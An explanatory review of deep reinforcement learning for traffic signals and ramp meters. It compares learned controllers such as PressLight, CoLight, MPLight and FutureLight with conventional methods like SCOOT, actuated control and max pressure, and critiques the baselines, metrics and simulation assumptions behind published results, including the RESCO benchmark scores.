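# Deep reinforcement learning for traffic signals and ramp meters: published results and their weak points

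## How signals and ramp meters are controlled, and what learning changes

A traffic signal controller is a roadside computer that switches the lights at a junction, dividing the time between streams of traffic that cannot safely move together. A ramp meter is a traffic light on a freeway on-ramp that limits how many vehicles enter. Engineers have mostly programmed both with timetables or with rules that respond to vehicle detectors. Over the past decade or so, researchers have published many studies of another method, deep reinforcement learning, in which a computer trains a neural network by trial and error to choose when the lights change. The training nearly always takes place in a simulator, and most published studies report shorter delays than under conventional control. How much these results mean depends a good deal on what conventional controllers already do, what their detectors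 register, and how researchers count delay.

### What a signal controller decides

Traffic reaches a junction in separate movements: through, left and right from each approach. A phase is a set of movements that get green together. The controller repeatedly decides which phase comes next and how long its green lasts. Safety rules limit both choices, whether the controller uses a neural network or a timetable.

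Changing phase takes time. After the green comes a yellow, which warns drivers, and usually a red clearance interval (often called all-red), during which vehicles already inside the junction leave it. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* (2008, since replaced by a second edition) explains how to calculate both. The yellow allows a driver one second to react and then time to brake at 10 feet per second squared. The red clearance allows a car time to drive across the junction. For a level approach at 30 miles per hour and a junction 70 feet wide, the yellow lasts 3.2 seconds and the red clearance 2.0 seconds, so a cycle of four phases spends about 21 seconds on changes. Drivers use part of the yellow, so not all of that is lost, but a controller that switches often to serve the longest queue loses time at every change. A simulation that omits this lost time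 will favour such a controller.

Each green also has a minimum length. FHWA gives 10 to 15 seconds as typical for through traffic on a fast major road and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A green that ends sooner than drivers expect raises the risk of rear-end crashes. A maximum green, typically 50 to 70 seconds on the same fast road, limits how long everyone else waits at red.

Pedestrian crossing time is often the tightest limit on signal timing. The walk signal normally lasts at least 7 seconds and is followed by a flashing clearance interval, whose length is the crossing distance divided by an assumed walking speed. At 3.5 feet per second, a 60-foot crossing takes 17 seconds, so one person pressing a button can make the controller hold a green for about 24 seconds even if there are no cars. FHWA's 2009 signal standards also require a buffer of at least 3 seconds with a steady "don't walk"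 hand.

North American controllers organize traffic movements using rings and barriers. Engineers number eight movements. In the Oregon Department of Transportation's *Signal Operation and Operational Approval*, the main road has through movements 2 and 6 and left turns 1 and 5, while the side street has through movements 4 and 8 and left turns 3 and 7. Movements 1 to 4 form one ring and 5 to 8 form the other. Only one movement in a ring runs at a time. The controller may pair it with a movement from the other ring if both are on the same side of the barrier, a point in the cycle that the two rings must cross together. So 2 can run with 6 (both directions of the main road) or with 5 (the left turn from the same approach), but never with 4 or 8, whose traffic would cross its path.

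There are eight permissible pairs of movements, four for each road. Practitioners use "phase" to mean a single numbered movement, but researchers working on learned controllers usually use it to mean a pair. By coincidence, there are eight phases under either definition.

### Timetables, detectors and optimisers

Fixed-time control repeats a preset plan and needs no detectors. The plan sets the cycle (one full round of phases), the split of green time between phases, and the offset, which is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at its neighbour. A good offset lets a platoon of cars arrive on green. Most cities keep several plans for different times of day. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say in *Chat2SPaT* that traffic agencies still use fixed-time control more than any other method, mainly because it is cheap and reliable. It suits downtown grids with regular traffic.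 It cannot respond to an accident or a football crowd unless somebody planned for one, and its plans become outdated as traffic patterns change.

Actuated control uses detectors, commonly wire loops in the road surface. A vehicle over the loop places a "call" for green. Once the minimum green has run, each further vehicle extends the green a little. If no vehicle arrives within a set interval (the passage time), the phase ends, or "gaps out". If vehicles keep coming while others wait at red, the phase ends at its maximum, or "maxes out". Semi-actuated control has detectors on the minor movements only, and the main road stays green until a call comes from a side street. Fully actuated control needs detectors for every movement and can skip a phase that has no call. A failed detector normally registers a permanent call, so its phase runs to the maximum in every cycle, which wastes green time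 but is safe.

FHWA calls fully actuated control the best form of operation for an isolated junction. A learned controller that has outperformed only a fixed-time plan at such a junction therefore still needs to be compared with actuated control.

Adaptive control continually re-optimises signal timings using measured traffic. The best-known example is SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique), which a British government laboratory began developing in 1973 and then worked on with three signal companies. TRL Software, the current vendor, says on its *SCOOT* product page that more than 350 towns and cities use it. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) described the original system in *SCOOT*. Detector loops sit at the upstream end of each street, as far from the stop line as possible. The computer uses the loop data to build a histogram of how traffic flow varies over one cycle,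 then adds the usual driving time to the stop line to predict when vehicles will arrive. Vehicles due during red join a modelled queue, which empties during green at a preset rate called the saturation flow.

Three routines then try small changes against this model:

- A few seconds before each scheduled change of phase, the split optimiser compares changing earlier, on time or later, and picks the option that gives the lowest load on the junction's most heavily loaded approach.
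- Once per cycle, the offset optimiser shifts all of a junction's timings by a few seconds if that should shorten queues on the adjoining streets.
- At intervals of at least two and a half minutes, the cycle optimiser lengthens or shortens the common cycle to keep the busiest junction at about 90% of its capacity.

Because the timings change gradually, a few bad decisions from faulty detector data do little harm. The 1981 version could not skip traffic phases or change their order. Its developers thought that an unpredictable order might cause accidents, a concern relevant to the many learned controllers that can pick any phase next.

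MOVA (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation) came from the same laboratory in the 1980s and serves isolated junctions. According to TransportXtra, it minimises delay until an approach becomes overloaded, then switches to maximising capacity. It needs detectors set back from the stop line. One of its tests, described in the notes on TRL Software's *MOVA M8*, checks whether the flow has fallen below saturation once the queue as far back as the "X-detector" has cleared, a sign that the green has served its main purpose. According to the vendor's page for TRL Software's *MOVA*, the system is installed at about half of the UK junctions where it could be used. A new controller for an isolated British junction may well have to beat MOVA, and beating a fixed-time plan is little evidence that it would.

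### Why a ramp meter can help

Limiting entry to a freeway can raise the number of vehicles it carries. Flow is density times speed. On an uncongested road extra vehicles add to the flow, but past a critical density speed falls faster than density rises, and the flow drops. This often starts at a merge, where drivers from the ramp push into small gaps, the drivers behind them brake, and a queue grows upstream. Vehicles then leave the front of that queue at a lower rate than the road carried before it formed, which traffic engineers call the capacity drop. The queue can also block off-ramps and trap drivers who were about to leave. A ramp meter is meant to hold freeway density just below the critical level, which it does by making vehicles queue on the ramp instead. Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2026), in *sumoITScontrol*, trace the practice to Chicago's Eisenhower Expressway in the 1960s.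 The controller sets the share of each signal cycle that shows green. The standard rule, ALINEA, adjusts that share to steer freeway occupancy, the percentage of time that a detector has a vehicle over it, towards a target. Engineers often set a minimum metering rate so that the ramp queue does not spill back into town streets.

### A junction as a learning problem

Every controller described so far follows a rule that engineers wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning a program finds the rule. At regular steps, say every five seconds, the learned controller receives a state, which is a list of numbers describing the junction, and selects an action. After traffic has moved, the program computes a reward, the number that training is supposed to maximise. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy.

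Researchers define the state, action and reward in different ways. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) cites counts from a systematic review of 26 years of work. Queue length was the most common component of the state, at 38%, followed by the current phase at 11%. In 62% of studies the action was the next phase and its duration, while 32% kept a cycle and adjusted its length or splits. The reward used queue length in 30% of studies, vehicle delay in 13%, waiting time in 9% and throughput in 4%.

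Queue length is a popular reward because it can be measured immediately. Most studies ultimately aim to reduce travel time, but a vehicle's travel time is known only when it leaves the network, perhaps ten minutes and a hundred signal decisions later. Queue length is a proxy for travel time, and a policy can do well on it but less well on travel time itself.

Reinforcement learning maximises a discounted sum of rewards: the current reward, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Later rewards matter at junctions because a green that empties one street may fill the next, so a greedy controller, which considers only the immediate reward, fails there. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is weighted at about 35%. If each step lasts five seconds, that reward is 50 seconds away, and the controller gives little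 weight to anything beyond the next couple of minutes.

Q-learning, a classic method from before the era of neural networks, estimates a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a: the discounted sum to expect after taking a in s and choosing well from then on. Training starts with arbitrary values and corrects them after each step. The update, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications*, give it, is

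Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward, s′ the state that follows, and α the step size. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

Suppose the reward is minus the number of queueing vehicles, and the current estimate of the value of giving green to the main road in some state is −20. The controller gives it green, five vehicles are left queueing, and the reward is −5. In the new state the best available action has a value of −16. The target is then −5 + 0.9 × (−16) = −19.4, which is 0.6 higher than the old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the program moves the estimate a tenth of the way, to −19.94. The step is small because a single outcome depends partly on luck, such as a gap in the traffic or a slow lorry, and the program can learn the action's value only by averaging over many visits to the state.

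During training, the program must sometimes pick actions at random, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries. No one would allow this on a public road for long, so training takes place in simulators.

A table of Q-values soon becomes too large to use. Eight lanes with queues of 0 to 20 vehicles make about 38 billion states, almost none of which the controller would visit twice. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns a value for each action. Experience with one pattern of queues then also changes the estimates for similar patterns. DQN uses two techniques to stabilize training. A replay buffer stores past steps, and training draws random batches from it, which breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive steps. A target network, a copy of the main network that stays frozen for a set number of steps,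 supplies the term max Q(s′, a′), so that the training target does not shift with every update.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, which suits continuous choices such as a metering rate. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates values used to evaluate the policy's choices.

SCOOT optimises signal timings live, using an explicit traffic model. A learned controller does its searching beforehand, so the computer at the junction only has to evaluate a neural network, which takes a fraction of a second. In principle the network can pick up patterns that no engineer thought to write down, but it lacks the kind of settings that engineers can inspect and correct in SCOOT. In a trial in Coventry, for example, SCOOT made journeys through one junction about 15% longer than under the existing control.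 Hunt and colleagues found that the system was calling an unneeded right-turn phase in every cycle, and when they changed the preset data, the excess fell to about 2%.

The theory also makes assumptions that do not hold on real streets. Chen and colleagues list three for the basic formulation: the controller observes the full state of the junction, the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of outcomes, and rewards are additive. A loop detector in the road registers only that a vehicle is present, so the controller has to infer the queue. The second assumption fails when controllers at several junctions learn at once, because each one's changing policy alters the traffic that reaches the others. One remedy is to train all the controllers together, which needs much more computing. Training each alone needs less computing but may leave the network as a whole worse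 off.

### Simulated traffic

Microscopic simulators move every vehicle separately. A car-following model sets each driver's acceleration from the vehicle's own speed and the speed of others, and other rules govern lane changes. The open-source simulator SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility) works this way and lets an outside program read detectors and switch signals. CityFlow, also open source, tracks single vehicles too, but it uses a simplified model so that it runs fast enough to train controllers across large networks. Macroscopic simulators treat traffic as a flow with a density and a speed. They are common in freeway research and take little computation.

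All traffic simulators leave things out. Chen and colleagues note that most simulations for learned controllers assume cars of one size with one free-flow speed, although real junctions also serve buses, cyclists and pedestrians. The loss of performance when a policy is moved from the simulator to the street is called the sim-to-real gap. Concern about this gap predates deep learning. The SCOOT team used simulation heavily to develop their system but did not treat the results as a reliable guide to performance, which they measured instead with instrumented cars in Glasgow and Coventry.

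### What a percentage is a percentage of

Four measures are common in the literature. Travel time is how long vehicles spend in the studied network, usually given as an average. If a study averages only completed trips, a controller that leaves some vehicles stuck until the simulation ends can look better than it is. Delay is the part of travel time that exceeds what the same trip would take at cruising speed. Queue length is the number of vehicles that are stopped or nearly stopped, and the cut-off speed varies between studies. Throughput is the number of vehicles that get through per hour. It distinguishes controllers only in heavy traffic, because in light traffic every vehicle gets through under any of them.

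The choice of performance measure alone can make a result several times larger. The SCOOT surveys compared SCOOT on real streets with newly optimised fixed-time plans.

| Area | Signals | Less travel time | The same saving as delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Glasgow | 40 | about 6% | 12% |
| Foleshill Road, Coventry | 9 | about 5.5% | about 27% |
| Spon End, Coventry | 13 | no significant difference | about 5%, estimated after corrections at two junctions |

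SCOOT saved almost the same share of travel time in Glasgow as on Foleshill Road in Coventry. Delay made up about half of each journey in Glasgow, where signals were 113 metres apart on average, but only about a fifth on Foleshill Road, where they were some 300 metres apart. A similar saving in travel time was therefore a far larger share of the delay on Foleshill Road, so the 27% cut in delay there doesn't mean that SCOOT worked twice as well as in Glasgow. The averages also combine results that varied considerably by time of day. In Glasgow, SCOOT cut travel time by 7% off-peak and 6% in the evening peak, but made no significant difference in the morning.

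The baseline, the controller that researchers compare a new one against, matters as much. Hunt and colleagues put SCOOT's reduction in delay across all three areas at about 12% compared with up-to-date plans, and estimated that it would exceed 20% compared with plans three to five years old. Suppose a fresh plan delays each vehicle by 40 seconds and SCOOT cuts that to 35.2, a 12% reduction. As traffic patterns change, delay under the old plan grows by about 3% a year, the lowest rate in their evidence, and reaches 44.8 seconds after four years. SCOOT's reduction is then 21%, although its own delay is still 35.2 seconds.

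Their evidence that fixed-time plans perform worse as they age is thin (one survey in Leicester and two unpublished calculations), but the plans almost certainly do get worse. Preparing a good set of them took one to two weeks of work per junction, and a researcher interested in a new algorithm has little reason to spend that effort on the method it will be compared with.

Random variation is another problem, and simulation makes it easy to overlook. Departure times, routes and lane changes in SUMO vary randomly between runs. Riehl and colleagues warn that small reported gains may fall within this noise, and that many studies rely on a single run or give no measure of spread. They also find that baseline controllers are often home-made, poorly documented or unavailable to other researchers. Even a standard rule can perform differently depending on where the programmer puts the detectors and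 over what interval the readings are averaged. If a study reports 5% less travel time from one simulated run, compared with a version of actuated control that is unavailable to others, readers can't tell whether the gain came from the learned controller, a badly tuned baseline or random variation in traffic.

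## PressLight: learning to balance queues at neighbouring junctions

PressLight, a learned controller from 2019, bases its reward on max pressure, a signal-control rule that needs no training and takes only a few lines of code. Researchers can test both on the same simulated streets to see how much, if at all, learning improves on the rule. Several groups have done this, and their results disagree.

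### Max pressure

Max pressure compares the queue for each movement with the traffic already on the road ahead. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1992 method for passing data through radio networks. Two groups adapted it to traffic signals two decades later, and the standard version is Pravin Varaiya's, from 2013.

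Let x(l, m) be the number of vehicles on road l waiting to enter road m. The weight of that movement is

w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) x(m, p)

where the sum runs over the roads p that drivers can take after m, and r(m, p) is the share who take each one. The pressure of a phase is the sum of c(l, m) w(l, m) over its movements, where c(l, m) is the saturation flow. At each time step the controller gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

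Suppose every movement has the same saturation flow, so it doesn't affect the choice. North-south queues of 12 and 8 cars feed roads holding 3 and 6, so the north-south pressure is (12 − 3) + (8 − 6) = 11. East-west queues of 10 and 5 feed roads holding 1 and 0, so the east-west pressure is (10 − 1) + (5 − 0) = 14. East-west gets green, although only 15 cars wait there and 20 wait north-south, because the north-south queue of 8 would run into the 6 cars already queued ahead.

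Varaiya proved that max pressure keeps the long-run average of the expected total queue bounded if some mix of the permitted phases, averaged over time, gives every movement more capacity than its traffic needs. No controller can do this when demand exceeds capacity. At each junction, max pressure uses only the queues there and on the roads just beyond it, the saturation flows and the turning shares, so it needs no forecast of demand.

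The proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths. Max pressure picks the phase that minimises an upper bound on the expected growth of this sum. For feasible demand, the sum's expected change in one step is at most k − ε|X|, where |X| is a measure of the queues' combined size and k and ε are positive constants. The sum is therefore expected to fall when the queues are long enough, and the long-run average of |X| cannot exceed k/ε.

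This theorem guarantees bounded queues at any feasible demand, but a bounded queue can still be long. A fixed-time plan with the right splits would do the same if engineers knew the demand in advance and it never changed. The theorem also relies on assumptions that real streets violate. It assumes that drivers turn in fixed proportions whatever the signals do, that each turning movement has its own queue, that a car leaving one queue joins the next instantly, and that queues occupy no road space, so a full road never blocks the junction behind it. The original version also ignores the time lost at each change of phase.

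Accounting for the time lost in switching could reverse the decision in the example. Al Asif and colleagues describe one remedy, from Liu and Gayah (2022), which multiplies the pressure of any phase that would require a switch by the fraction of the step left after the lost time. With a 15-second step and 5 seconds lost, that fraction is two thirds. If north-south already has green, the east-west pressure falls from 14 to 9.3, below the north-south pressure of 11, so the lights don't change.

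### How PressLight works

PressLight's predecessor was IntelliLight (2018), a deep Q-network for single junctions. Its state included an image of the traffic, and its reward was a weighted sum of several measures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) objected in *PressLight* that results with such a reward depend heavily on the weights, which researchers had been setting by trial and error. They wanted a reward grounded in theory and a state no larger than that reward required.

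The controller at each junction receives the current phase, the number of vehicles on each exiting lane, and the number in each third of every entering lane. With twelve lanes in and twelve out, that makes 48 counts, against thousands of values for an image. Its action is to choose one of four phases (straight ahead or left, for each of the two roads), in any order. The pressure of a movement from lane l to lane m is

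w(l, m) = x(l)/xmax(l) − x(m)/xmax(m)

where x is the number of vehicles on a lane and xmax the most it can hold. The reward is minus the sum of the absolute values of these differences. Each controller is a DQN. The controllers exchange no messages, and each one learns about its neighbours only through the counts on its exiting lanes.

Max pressure uses the current queues to select the best phase for the current step. PressLight estimates the discounted sum of future rewards, so it can in principle hold a green for a platoon that has not yet reached the stop line. The lane segments help by indicating roughly how far away the platoon is.

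Because pressure is calculated with absolute values, zero is the best possible score. An empty junction gets that score, but so does one where every incoming and outgoing lane is half full. Such a balance is unlikely to last near the edge of a network, where cars drive away freely.

Wei and colleagues argue that maximising this reward minimises travel time. They begin with Varaiya's theorem and state that the optimal policy for their reward also keeps queues bounded. They infer maximum throughput from bounded queues, and minimum travel time from maximum throughput. The weak step is the one from max pressure to the learned policy, because Varaiya's proof depends on choosing the phase with the highest pressure at every time step, and a policy that minimises a discounted sum of imbalances may well choose another. The claim also concerns an ideal policy, which a trained network only approximates,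 and equal throughput does not imply equal travel time. The training curves, in which pressure and average travel time fell together, are better support.

Wei and colleagues also added PressLight's changes to IntelliLight one at a time, on a simulated main road with six junctions. Under steady heavy traffic, adding the counts on exiting lanes cut average travel time from 233 to 202 seconds. Dividing lanes into segments cut it only to 200, and the pressure reward cut it to 160. When demand on the same road had a peak, the exit-lane counts raised travel time from 258 to 281 seconds. The segments then cut it to 196, and the new reward cut it to 185. The reward, the part with the theory behind it, therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement in steady traffic but only about a sixth in peaked traffic.

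### The 2019 results

All the experiments ran in CityFlow. On the six-junction road, heavy demand meant 1,400 vehicles an hour on the main road and 420 on each side street, while light demand meant 600 and 180. Six other data sets came from traffic counts on real roads in Jinan in China, State College in Pennsylvania, and Manhattan. The table gives average travel time in seconds.

| Road | Junctions | Fixed-time | Max pressure | IntelliLight | PressLight |
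|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, heavy and steady | 6 | 325 | 262 | 233 | 160 |
| Synthetic, heavy with a peak | 6 | 246 | 226 | 258 | 185 |
| Qingdao Road, Jinan | 3 | 317 | 567 | 58 | 55 |
| Beaver Avenue, State College | 5 | 336 | 223 | 339 | 92 |
| 8th Avenue, Manhattan | 16 | 433 | 413 | 471 | 223 |
| 9th Avenue, Manhattan | 16 | 470 | 371 | 726 | 149 |
| 10th Avenue, Manhattan | 16 | 347 | 393 | 310 | 161 |
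| 11th Avenue, Manhattan | 16 | 369 | 225 | 340 | 141 |

PressLight's average travel time in simulation was 18% to 90% lower than max pressure's, including the two light-traffic cases. On a grid of nine junctions with steady heavy traffic, the average was 251 seconds with PressLight and 540 with max pressure.

Some of these results are hard to accept as a fair comparison. On Qingdao Road, which has three junctions, travel times under max pressure were ten times those under PressLight and much worse than those under a crude fixed signal timetable. PressLight evidently kept the traffic moving, so demand was probably within capacity, and max pressure should also have coped unless lost time or full roads prevented it. A short time step could have caused this by making the signals switch often. Another table gives max pressure the same travel time, to the hundredth of a second, under steady and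 peaked demand on a ten-junction road, which looks like a copying error.

Wei and colleagues write that they tuned every method carefully, apart from the random offsets of the fixed-time plan. But that plan gave every phase 15 seconds, even though the synthetic main road carried more than three times the traffic of a side street. Their other preset plan, a green wave, is optimal only for steady one-way traffic, and they ran it on two-way traffic with turns. They did not test actuated control or SCOOT. Max pressure was potentially the strongest conventional baseline, because Kouvelas, Lioris and colleagues (2014) had found in simulation that it stabilised the queues on a main road where fully actuated control did not.

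A smaller experiment is more convincing because the best signal timing is known. Traffic was steady and one-way with no turns, and cars travelled at about 10 metres per second between junctions 300 metres apart, so each green should start 30 seconds after the one before. PressLight learned almost exactly that offset without any programmed coordination, and it matched the travel time of the ideal green wave. It also learned to divide green time between the main road and side streets in proportion to demand, at about 25 seconds to 15.

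### What the simulated streets left out

The simulations included 5 seconds of yellow and red at each change of phase, which many early studies of max pressure omitted. But the published set-up leaves out pedestrians, whose crossing time would hold a green for 20 seconds or more. It also lets the controller run the phases in any order, which SCOOT's developers had refused to allow on safety grounds.

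Both omissions probably make the results look better than they should. Studies in Al Asif and colleagues' review generally find lower delay when max pressure can pick any phase than when it must follow a fixed cycle, so any controller with the same freedom could achieve some of PressLight's advantage over a timetable. The review also covers a version of max pressure that forces a walk signal once pedestrians have waited for a set time. In simulation, shorter limits cut pedestrian delay substantially but increased delay and reduced throughput for vehicles.

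PressLight takes as input exact counts of the vehicles in each third of a lane, which a single loop detector cannot supply. The drivers in its simulations never change route, a limitation that Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Route changes might matter particularly for pressure. Smith and Mounce (2024), whom Al Asif and colleagues cite, analysed a network of two junctions and four routes where drivers switch to whichever route is quicker. Taking account of downstream queues raised delay at one junction and did not lower it at the other. This network is too small to prove much about cities, but it shows that accounting for downstream queues does not always help.

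### CoLight and MPLight

Later work in this line tried to make controllers cooperate over larger areas. *CoLight* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used a graph attention network, which learns how much weight each junction should give to information from each neighbour. It also replaced the pressure reward with the negative of the queue length at the junction.

MPLight also uses pressure, but it was designed to control large numbers of junctions. In *Toward A Thousand Lights*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) trained one neural network for all junctions, with a shared replay buffer, and ran it on a simulation of 2,510 traffic lights in Manhattan. Its state is the current phase and the pressures of up to twelve movements, and it chooses among eight phases. Sharing a network is difficult when junctions differ in shape and traffic, so MPLight uses an existing design called FRAP, which learns how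 phases compete for green. This competition is much the same across junctions.

MPLight's reward also differs slightly from PressLight's. It subtracts the total queue on exiting lanes from the total queue on entering lanes before taking the absolute value, so opposite imbalances partly cancel. If one movement has a pressure of −2 and another +1, the imbalance is 3 under PressLight and 1 under MPLight. MPLight later became one of the algorithms in RESCO, a benchmark that uses calibrated models of German cities.

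### Max pressure with better settings

In 2020, *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, a paper on another learned controller, stated that earlier learning methods had not surpassed max pressure, which contradicts the PressLight results. A direct test the following year supported this claim. In *Efficient Pressure*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the PressLight and CoLight papers had not specified how long each phase lasts. They set it to 15 seconds for every method and reran the comparison in CityFlow. In *Expression might be enough*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), from the same group, then added a larger network and an improved rule, Advanced-MP.

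Plain max pressure counts only queueing vehicles, so it may end a green just as a platoon arrives. Advanced-MP also counts the moving vehicles that could reach the junction within the next step, which are those within 165 metres at 11 metres per second and 15-second steps. It multiplies this count by a weight and keeps the current green if the product exceeds the highest pressure of any phase. Advanced-CoLight is CoLight with the same two kinds of information as input. The table combines the two papers' results, again as average travel time in seconds.

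| Controller | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 428 | 369 | 383 | 496 | 407 | 1,507 |
| Max pressure | 274 | 245 | 246 | 289 | 349 | 1,180 |
| PressLight | 315 | 265 | 258 | 386 | 458 | not tested |
| MPLight | 297 | 270 | 276 | 315 | 358 | 1,321 |
| CoLight | 272 | 252 | 250 | 297 | 347 | 1,066 |
| Advanced-MP | 254 | 239 | 235 | 279 | 319 | 1,060 |
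| Advanced-CoLight | 246 | 233 | 229 | 270 | 311 | 970 |

The Jinan network has 12 junctions, Hangzhou 16 and New York 192. PressLight's travel times were 5% to 34% longer than those of plain max pressure, and on one Hangzhou data set they were longer even than the timetable's. Max pressure also beat MPLight everywhere. CoLight was roughly level with max pressure on the small networks and about 10% better in New York, where cooperation between junctions may matter more.

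Comparing Advanced-MP with Advanced-CoLight gives the cleanest estimate of what learning contributes, since the two use nearly the same information. Learning cut average travel time by about 3% on the five small data sets and by 8.5% in New York. The choice of inputs mattered at least as much. When Wu and colleagues changed only CoLight's inputs, from vehicle counts to queue differences averaged across each road's lanes, its travel times fell by 5% to 7%.

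These comparisons are also biased, this time possibly in favour of the rules. The group chose 15 seconds after trial runs on the same data sets, and reported Advanced-MP with whichever weight worked best. They trained all the learned controllers with the same learning rates and buffer sizes, which may have suited some of them badly. The main tables give averages of three runs without a measure of spread, so gaps of 1% or 2% mean little.

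Step length matters a great deal for the rules as well. Al Asif and colleagues ran six versions of max pressure on a simulated grid of 64 junctions, with steps from 6 to 24 seconds and five random seeds for each setting. The best step length differed substantially between versions, so a study that runs max pressure at one arbitrary step length may be comparing a tuned controller with an untuned baseline. PressLight and MPLight are now used as baselines themselves, including in *VLALight* (2026), which describes a controller based on a vision-language model. A new method that beats them would not necessarily beat a well-tuned rule.

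Reinforcement learning may do more good tuning a rule than replacing one. Al Asif and colleagues summarise work by Wang and colleagues (2022), who built a version of max pressure that switches phase only when the gain in pressure exceeds a threshold. With hand-set curves for the weights and threshold, it cut total delay in SUMO by about 10% compared with an earlier rule that takes account of vehicle positions. Tuning the curves with reinforcement learning increased the cut to about 44%.

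Max pressure has shown much smaller gains on real roads than in simulation. In simulations on the five Jinan and Hangzhou data sets, plain max pressure cut average travel time by 14% to 42% compared with fixed-time control. In a field trial that Al Asif and colleagues report, a cyclic version based on travel times cut travel time by 4% compared with an optimised fixed-time plan. The versions and streets differ, but differences in the quality of the fixed-time plans could alone explain a good part of the gap.

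### FutureLight and planned routes

*FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the planned routes and departure times held by navigation services as inputs. In its example, two cars are waiting north-south and one is waiting east-west, so a controller that uses only current traffic gives green to north-south. If four more cars will arrive from the west and east within 30 seconds, east-west is the better choice.

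FutureLight forecasts these arrivals with a fast simulator that tracks the order of vehicles in each lane and uses a trained model to estimate how long each vehicle will take to drive along the lane. The DQN uses the forecast in its state, its reward and its estimate of future value. Every change of lights alters the forecast, so to save time the program recomputes only the affected vehicles and stops once it has forecast as far ahead as it needs. On the New York network, this cut re-simulation time from 48 minutes to 0.6 minutes. Xu and colleagues report that training was more than 30 times faster and that traffic performance was consistently better in their experiments.

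The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) describes a learned controller that accounts for congestion further upstream without using route plans. In simulations of Sheppard Avenue, the controller cut vehicles' total time spent by up to 19% compared with the city's own signal plan.

SCOOT already forecasts arrivals from its upstream loops. Route plans add where each car will turn, if enough drivers share their routes and follow them. A pressure rule could use the same data. Gao and Zhang (2022) had already added measured arrival flows to max pressure, and Al Asif and colleagues report that this improved throughput, queues and delay in simulation, especially when arrivals fluctuated. Researchers would need to give FutureLight's route forecasts to a similar rule and compare its results with FutureLight's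 to find out how much of FutureLight's gain comes from training.

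## RESCO: the same algorithms on calibrated models of German cities

PressLight, CoLight and MPLight were tested in CityFlow, mostly on straight main roads and regular grids. Other controllers were tested with different simulators, street layouts and assumptions about sensors, so it was hard to tell which learned controller was best, or whether any suited an irregular junction. In *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), Ault and Sharon tried to settle this by running several learned controllers on the same streets. Their benchmark, RESCO (Reinforced Signal Control), is free software built on SUMO.

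### Six pieces of two cities

RESCO uses existing SUMO models of Cologne and Ingolstadt, with real road layouts and traffic calibrated to each city. Ault and Sharon took a single junction, a corridor along a main road and a congested downtown region from each model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Joint Control of Traffic Light Signaling* (2023) reuses these networks and notes that the vehicles' departure times and routes are predetermined. Every training episode therefore replays the same trips, and RESCO scores a controller on the traffic it trained on.

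Every ten seconds the controller at each junction picks any permitted phase. A change costs three seconds of yellow, against five seconds of yellow and red in the PressLight experiments, so switching is cheap. RESCO can supply exact queues, speeds and waiting times for each lane up to 200 metres from the junction, and each algorithm takes the inputs it was designed for. There are four main learned controllers:

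- IDQN gives each junction its own deep Q-network, with no communication between junctions. Its convolutional layers combine data from the lanes of each incoming road, and its reward is minus the total waiting time. Ault, Sharon and a colleague had published this design a year earlier.
- IPPO uses nearly the same network but trains it with proximal policy optimisation, an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy.
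- MPLight is the pressure-based controller described earlier, with one network for all junctions.
- FMA2C adds a layer of management. One network sets goals for a group of junctions, and the networks at the junctions learn to follow them.

The baselines are the fixed-time plan that came with each city model, max pressure, and a greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most queueing and approaching vehicles. They do not include actuated control or anything like SCOOT.

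### The 2021 scores

The table gives average delay per vehicle in seconds. Each score comes from a controller's best training episode, averaged over five random seeds.

| Network | Junctions | Vehicles per hour | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt, single | 1 | 1,715 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 28.3 | 25.4 |
| Ingolstadt, corridor | 7 | 3,030 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 |
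| Ingolstadt, region | 21 | 4,280 | 59.6 | 67.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 |
| Cologne, single | 1 | 2,015 | 26.1 | 55.1 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Cologne, corridor | 3 | 2,856 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 83.7 | 25.4 |
| Cologne, region | 8 | 2,046 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 60.4 | 33.3 |

MPLight and FMA2C, which both coordinate junctions, had each been published as the new state of the art. IDQN, which does not coordinate junctions, produced less delay than either on all six networks, 9% to 71% less than MPLight and 5% to 36% less than FMA2C.

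Scoring each controller by its best episode favours unstable ones, since a controller needs to do well only once. IPPO's lowest delay in four rows is therefore misleading. It has the best score of the four controllers on the Cologne corridor, although it failed to converge there. MPLight's delay in the Ingolstadt region was 78 seconds at episode 64, but rose to more than 200 seconds by the end of training. Over the last ten episodes, IDQN did best everywhere except in the Cologne region.

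### Why the coordinated methods struggled

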